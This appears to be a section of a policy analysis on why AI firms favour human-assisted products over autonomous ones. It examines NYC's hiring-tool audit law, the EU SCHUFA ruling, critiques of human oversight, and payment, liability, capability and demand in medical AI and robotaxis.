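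### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain automated hiring tools for race and sex bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, so whether a tool needs an audit depends on the employer's account of how its staff use it.

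The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), limits that phrase to cases where the employer relies only on the tool's score or ranking, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors, including a person's judgement. If an employer gives a résumé score 40% of the weight, experience 35% and an interview 25%, the law applies. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and experience, the law probably no longer applies, although the software is the same and mostly the same people may be hired.

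DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, explains that an employer can't avoid the law just by having a person choose among the finalists, because screening counts as an employment decision. But the law doesn't cover an employer that uses the same tool to search a résumé bank for people to invite, because those people haven't applied. While the city was drafting the rule, the research institute Data & Society warned in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the rule defined covered tools too narrowly.

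Few employers appear to have complied publicly. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures can't give a rate of non-compliance. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, may have hidden the report somewhere obscure, or may be breaking the law. The sample also consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates. The title *Null Compliance* refers to this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one breaking the law. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them, but nobody checked whether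 they were right.

One employer replied that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs, which is evidence that the law changed behaviour. This employer withdrew from the covered use rather than moving to a less scrutinised one. Some employers also appear to have understood the law and disliked the result. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Publishing a poor result could help a rejected applicant sue, so these employers were avoiding a burden, and clearer definitions would not have changed their minds. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below 0.8, the usual rule of thumb for possible discrimination, but auditors said that many tools on the market do worse.

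A state audit in December 2025 found that the city had barely enforced the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, which undermines the then commissioner's statement in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that it had not received a significant number of complaints. Mayuga also told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI.

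The audit reveals little about employers that have published no bias audit. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published one, so the comptroller was checking how well the most visible employers complied. DCWP accepted most of the recommendations but declined to create a process for finding violators that no one has complained about. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* predicted tougher enforcement under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and advised companies to list their hiring tools. Law firms sell that kind of advice, so they have a reason to predict tougher enforcement, but DCWP does now have more money and staff. The department could find out whether employers reduced the software's official role to escape the law by demanding their scoring procedures from before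 and after July 2023.

### When the score decides in practice

The EU's highest court took a different approach in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a low score. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

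The judges worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The customer could then demand an explanation from the bank, which did not know how the score worked, but not from the agency that did.

An employer could not pass the SCHUFA test by changing the weights in a formula if low scorers still almost never got an interview. For clinical risk scores, the US exemption depends on what the maker intends, whereas the SCHUFA test would depend on how often clinicians depart from the score.

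The approach has two drawbacks. Someone has to collect data on scores and outcomes, and an agency as passive as DCWP was until recently would not do that. The court also did not say what share of decisions must follow the score before a lender is drawing on it "strongly", so a company can't know in advance whether it meets that test. New York's rule is clearer and easier to design around. Calfee and Craswell's analysis suggests that the vaguer European test could make firms either too cautious or too bold.

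### The case against relying on oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argues that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them, and that the policies cause harm by making flawed tools seem acceptable to use. Vendors can shift responsibility to agencies, and agencies can shift it to the officials who sign off on each decision, who tend to get the blame when something goes wrong.

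The experiments on clinicians and drivers support Green's claim about ability, though people do catch some errors, and catch more when they have time and independent information. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test because it is true only if some agencies would have rejected or fixed the tool had they been unable to promise supervision. If an agency would have bought the tool anyway, weak supervision is a small improvement over none.

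In the exempt uses of AI, though, the mechanism Green describes is written into the law. A promise of supervision reassures the buyer of clinical software and can also exempt the product from FDA review. Tesla likewise relied on the supervising driver when it told California that its software was Level 2.

Defenders of oversight reply that it works if someone designs it and measures the result. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's output and the final decision, then counting both corrections and changes from right to wrong. Chanda and colleagues' experiment had this structure, which makes its counts informative. Airports have long inserted fake weapons into X-ray images to see whether screeners notice them. A hospital could similarly insert wrong recommendations into training cases to measure how often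 its staff catch them.

This reply is persuasive about what supervision could be, but the makers of exempt products aren't required to do any of it. Hospitals that check their predictive models usually test accuracy, which doesn't show whether nurses catch the models' mistakes. Green's own proposal is close to the defenders' position. He wants an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit that evidence to public review, before it adopts the tool.

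In medicine, that would mean a small premarket review of the software and its supervisor together. A maker might run a simulated trial with a few dozen clinicians, as several of these research teams did, and publish how often the clinicians caught the software's errors and how often they wrongly overrode it. This would cost far less than companies reported spending to get a moderate-risk device through the FDA. But a company that had chosen the exemption to avoid paying for evidence would have less reason to choose it, because it would still have to pay for some.

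## Other reasons firms favour assistance products

Even without a regulator, a company might put a person in charge of its AI or keep the AI away from medical decisions. Insurers may refuse to pay for software that decides alone, and patients may sue its maker when it errs. The software may not be good enough to work alone, or customers may mainly want help with their paperwork. Any of these reasons could lead a company to sell the same products it would sell to avoid review.

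### Who pays for the product

American insurers mostly pay doctors and hospitals for each visit, test or procedure (fee-for-service). PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), a report on a workshop held by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, uses high blood pressure to show why this system disadvantages software that works alone. If the software drafts a new dose and a doctor approves it, the doctor may be able to bill for some of that work. If the software changes the dose by itself, there may be no visit to bill for and no licensed person to send the bill. A hospital that earns money from visits also has little reason to buy software that prevents them. PHTI rates fee-for-service as a partial fit for assistive AI and a poor fit for autonomous AI, based on the views of industry leaders rather than measurements.

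Companies could therefore prefer assistants even if device rules were perfectly clear. When Obermeyer criticised the FDA in his testimony to Congress, he also said that the private sector invests too little in health AI, largely because of "paralyzing uncertainty over the prices that insurers will pay". He thinks the problem is that companies develop too few good clinical tools, not that hospitals are slow to adopt them. He offers no data for this, and his own company would benefit from a larger market for clinical AI.

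In the earlier numerical example, a one-in-ten chance that the FDA would refuse the reviewed product was enough to make the firm sell the exempt one. A one-in-ten chance that no insurer would pay for the reviewed product, leaving it with no income, would lower its value by the same amount. An observer who saw only the firm's choice could not tell whether uncertainty about review or about payment had caused it.

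Insurers rarely pay separately for clinical AI. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined claims for 16 million privately insured adults. Between 2018 and 2023, insurers paid for AI software 14,133 times for 8,272 patients, or about one adult in 1,900. Use rose from 335 services in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, but about three-quarters of the total was a single service that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. An earlier claims study, *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices*, found that only AI for coronary artery disease and for diabetic eye disease had passed 10,000 claims, although the FDA had authorised about 640 AI devices by the end of 2022. Both studies understate how much hospitals use AI because they miss software that is built into scanners or bought outright.

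Even a billing code may not bring payment. *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence* reports only two machine-learning algorithms with permanent codes. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* reports that several others had temporary codes, which record use but do not guarantee payment. Software that spots polyps during a colonoscopy has FDA clearance, and randomised trials support it. But *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* reports that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, has no general payment for it, so hospitals usually absorb the cost.

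Payment does not explain everything, because companies still take products through review. The FDA cleared 295 AI devices in 2025, according to The Regulatory Review. Scanner makers can recover software costs through the price of the machine, so missing payments probably deter start-ups more. Better incentives may not be enough either. PHTI cites a survey of 276 organisations whose contracts reward them for keeping patients' total costs down, and only a third had adopted digital technology for a major chronic condition. Health insurers' payments also cannot explain why carmakers and avionics firms sell assistants.

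### Who pays when the software is wrong

When a doctor follows bad advice from an AI assistant, the injured patient will usually sue the doctor or the hospital. The software's maker can often rely on the learned-intermediary doctrine, under which a company that adequately warns the doctor has generally met its duty to warn the patient. CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm*, an article by a health lawyer and an investor, concludes that this protects manufacturers while clinicians face the malpractice claims. Contracts can protect makers too. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that, in an Alabama case over a patient's death, the developer of a heart-screening tool escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

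A maker loses most of that protection if no doctor makes the decision. Suppose an autonomous system reads 100,000 scans a year, and its mistakes lead to ten successful claims of $300,000 each. The claims cost $3 million, or $30 a scan. A maker that charged $40 a scan would spend most of its revenue on claims. If it sold the same software to advise doctors, their insurers might pay much of the cost. The maker therefore has a reason to keep a doctor in charge whatever the FDA requires.

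Liability may also weaken doctors' supervision of the software. *Docs' AI risk* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes research with mock juries suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Real juries may decide differently, but a doctor who believes the finding will overrule the software less often. The firm's software would then decide more patients' cases, while the doctor remained legally responsible for them.

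Doctors are trying to change this. In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, proposed dividing liability among doctors, developers and health systems. Its framework also targets indemnification clauses, which can make a hospital cover the software vendor's legal losses, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. The following month the AMA called for laws to protect doctors who use AI as intended and to require AI companies to carry liability insurance.

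Some companies have already accepted liability for autonomous products. Digital Diagnostics took out malpractice insurance for its diabetic-eye software, which the FDA authorised in 2018. That type of service later got one of the two permanent billing codes, and competitors won clearance for similar systems. In January 2026 Utah let the start-up Doctronic use AI to renew some routine prescriptions without a doctor's approval, after doctors had checked the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Doctronic also bought malpractice insurance covering the AI. Mercedes-Benz accepted responsibility for crashes while Drive Pilot was driving, though it later dropped the system over cost and demand.

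Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has no driver who could be held responsible for a crash. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared 25.3 million driverless miles with the claims records of human drivers. Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, while human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance. Waymo helped write the study, but claims are harder to overlook than minor crashes because someone is asking for money. A company can afford to accept liability if its product rarely hurts anyone.

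In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, finding that its cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them. Cruise reportedly paid the pedestrian at least $8 million. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis and moved the work to driver assistance and personal cars, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

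Liability, regulatory enforcement and the technology's limits all contributed to General Motors' move from a reviewed use to a less reviewed one, though the company's public explanation does not show how much each mattered. Unclear rules were not the main cause, because Cruise had obtained its permits and lost them after a serious crash.

Selling a product as assistance does not always protect its maker from liability. A Miami jury held Tesla partly responsible for an Autopilot crash. But companies that abandoned an autonomous product because they couldn't insure it are hard to find, so the examples of Waymo and Digital Diagnostics may make liability look like less of an obstacle than it is. Regulation and liability can also interact. Rogers found that exemptions from device review drew in more new firms when they did not increase the risk of lawsuits.

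### Whether the software could work alone

If capability is the main constraint, assistants should come first in every field, even those without premarket review, and autonomous products should follow in narrow tasks as error rates fall. Programming fits this pattern. No regulator certifies coding tools, yet GitHub's Copilot, released in 2021, began by suggesting code that a programmer could accept or reject. Systems that complete whole programming tasks came later, as the models improved.

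Driverless taxis also took a long time where the rules were light. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Arizona asked companies for little more than a written statement that their driverless cars met certain conditions. Waymo did not open driverless rides to the general public there until October 2020. California let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023. California's stricter rules may explain part of the nearly three-year gap, but San Francisco is also harder to drive in than the suburbs of Phoenix.

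Waymo's cars can now clearly drive alone within their service areas. A 2025 study by the company's researchers covered 56.7 million driverless miles and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. The cars still make mistakes that a good human driver would not. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because some cars had driven past stopped school buses.

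Autonomous medical software has passed review in narrow tasks. The FDA's evidence for the diabetic-eye system came from a trial in primary care clinics, with usable results from 819 patients. The software found 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. The FDA authorised it despite the missed cases. Many people with diabetes skip their yearly visit to an eye specialist, so the alternative was often no examination, and a false alarm led only to an appointment with a specialist.

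The European company Oxipit chose a similarly narrow task. In 2022 its ChestLink system got European certification to report on chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only when it was highly confident they were normal. Both products passed review by limiting what the software decides, rather than by keeping a person in charge.

It is harder to tell whether language models could have worked alone in medicine. An article in The Regulatory Review by a company founder cites estimates that models used for clinical decisions invent information in 8 to 20% of cases. That would be far too high for unsupervised prescribing, although such rates vary by task and soon go out of date. Supervision may not fix the problem, since in Chanda and colleagues' exam-style experiment, physicians who checked the software made more errors than it did alone.

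PHTI's *Clinical AI* reports that the technology for autonomous care is advancing faster than the policy, payment and evidence that would support its use. For high blood pressure, for example, it cites randomised trials in which assistive AI helped doctors follow guidelines and lower patients' blood pressure. For autonomous coaching, it cites a pilot with no comparison group, in which blood pressure fell over 24 weeks. The evidence for autonomous systems may be weaker because they are less capable, or because companies won't pay for trials of a service that nobody can bill for, in which case a payment problem would look like a limit of the technology.

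### Whether customers wanted an assistant anyway

Hospitals have good reasons to buy administrative AI first. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites a survey of large health systems in which every respondent had adopted AI for clinical documentation. According to *Why AI is good for our health but may hurt our wallets* (2024), hospitals buy billing software without any device review, although privacy and consumer-protection agencies can still act against its makers.

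Note-taking software saves little time, about two hours per physician a year in one study that PHTI cites. Those two hours are worth a few hundred dollars. The software can raise income by much more, because doctors can charge more for a complex visit and a fuller note supports the higher charge. One hospital group earned an extra $1,004 a month per clinician, about $12,000 a year, after installing a note-taking system. That figure comes from a study of customers of Suki, which sells the software, so it is probably higher than a typical hospital would get. Doctors may also value the software because it makes their work less tiring.

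Hospitals and insurers also buy AI to deal with each other. Insurers require advance approval for some treatments, and hospitals use AI to write the requests while insurers use it to assess them. Participants in PHTI's workshop described "bot wars", in which automated messages increase the number of exchanges over each request. Neither side wants to answer by hand while the other automates, which creates demand unrelated to the FDA.

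That demand depends on how insurers pay. Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare, expects AI to "turbocharge" medical billing and raise costs in the short term (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). Some insurers have begun cutting payments for visits they think hospitals have billed too highly. If those cuts spread, note-taking software will lose some of its financial appeal.

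Payment also affects the choice between clinical and administrative tools. Loud and Sandalow (2026) concluded in *Paying for AI in U.S. Health Care*, a Bipartisan Policy Center brief, that gaps in Medicare's payments had led health systems to favour administrative tasks, where the returns are more reliable. Bettelheim (2026) reports this finding in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*. If the finding is right, payment policy rather than device regulation has moved hospitals towards uses with less review.

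Demand explains why firms offer note-taking software better than it explains how they market medical chatbots. People want diagnoses from ChatGPT, and OpenAI knows they ask for them. If OpenAI were only following demand, it would advertise diagnosis. Its statement that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis must have another reason, such as device rules, the risk of lawsuits or doubts about accuracy.

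### Patterns that overlap

The table compares these explanations with regulatory burden and the two kinds of regulatory uncertainty. The last column shows which other cause is hardest to distinguish from each one using current data.

| Explanation | What companies should sell | What should change their choice | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Tools that raise income or cut costs; reviewed products mainly where insurers pay | New prices or billing codes | Uncertainty about the route |
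| Liability | Products that leave the final decision to the customer; autonomy only from firms that can insure it | Laws that move liability to makers | Uncertainty about the boundary |
| Capability | Assistants in every field, then autonomy in narrow tasks | Better systems | Burden, in high-risk uses |
| Demand | Whatever customers gain most from, reviewed or not | Changes in customers' costs or income | Burden, in administrative software |
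| Regulatory burden | Products just outside a clear boundary, especially for small markets | Cheaper or faster review | Capability and demand |
| Uncertainty about the route | Exempt versions from firms short of cash; delays from others | Published evidence requirements | Payment |
| Uncertainty about the boundary | Trimmed products, or bold ones if enforcement is weak | A clear line and consistent enforcement | Liability |

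Uncertainty about payment and about the regulatory route both make an expensive trial risky, and both hurt start-ups most. A change in Medicare payment may soon help to separate their effects. In July 2026 Medicare proposed paying separately for "software as a medical service" in hospital outpatient care, according to Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*, and its November payment rule recognised the category. If uncertain payment has held companies back, they should submit more software of this kind to the FDA even though the evidence requirements have not changed.

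Medicare's ACCESS programme will be less useful as a test. Landi (2026) reports in *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions* that the programme pays digital health companies according to patients' results and that Medicare expanded it in September 2026. Obermeyer notes that the FDA also planned to relax its advance requirements for AI devices in the programme. If many companies join, either change could be the reason.

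Liability and uncertainty about the boundary of device regulation lead companies to write the same disclaimers. A sentence saying that the doctor makes the final decision helps in a lawsuit and helps keep the product outside device regulation. If only some states adopt the AMA's proposals, researchers could compare the products companies offer in the two groups. Federal device law would be the same in all of them, so a difference would be evidence that liability matters.

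Comparing England with the United States could help show whether note-taking software has grown because of demand or because of its light regulatory burden. Since 2025, England's health service has told hospitals that software which summarises consultations should be registered as at least a low-risk medical device. If English hospitals adopt it about as quickly as American ones, demand is probably the main reason for its growth. The comparison would be limited, because makers of the lowest-risk devices can certify their own products, which costs much less than an FDA clearance.

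It is hardest to tell whether technical limits or regulation is holding a product back when a failure could kill many people, because regulators want the same evidence that would show whether the system works. A runway camera without proof of extreme reliability may be unsafe, or it may be safe but too expensive to prove safe. Delays under more flexible review, as in Merlin's military project, suggest engineering or money problems rather than regulatory burden.
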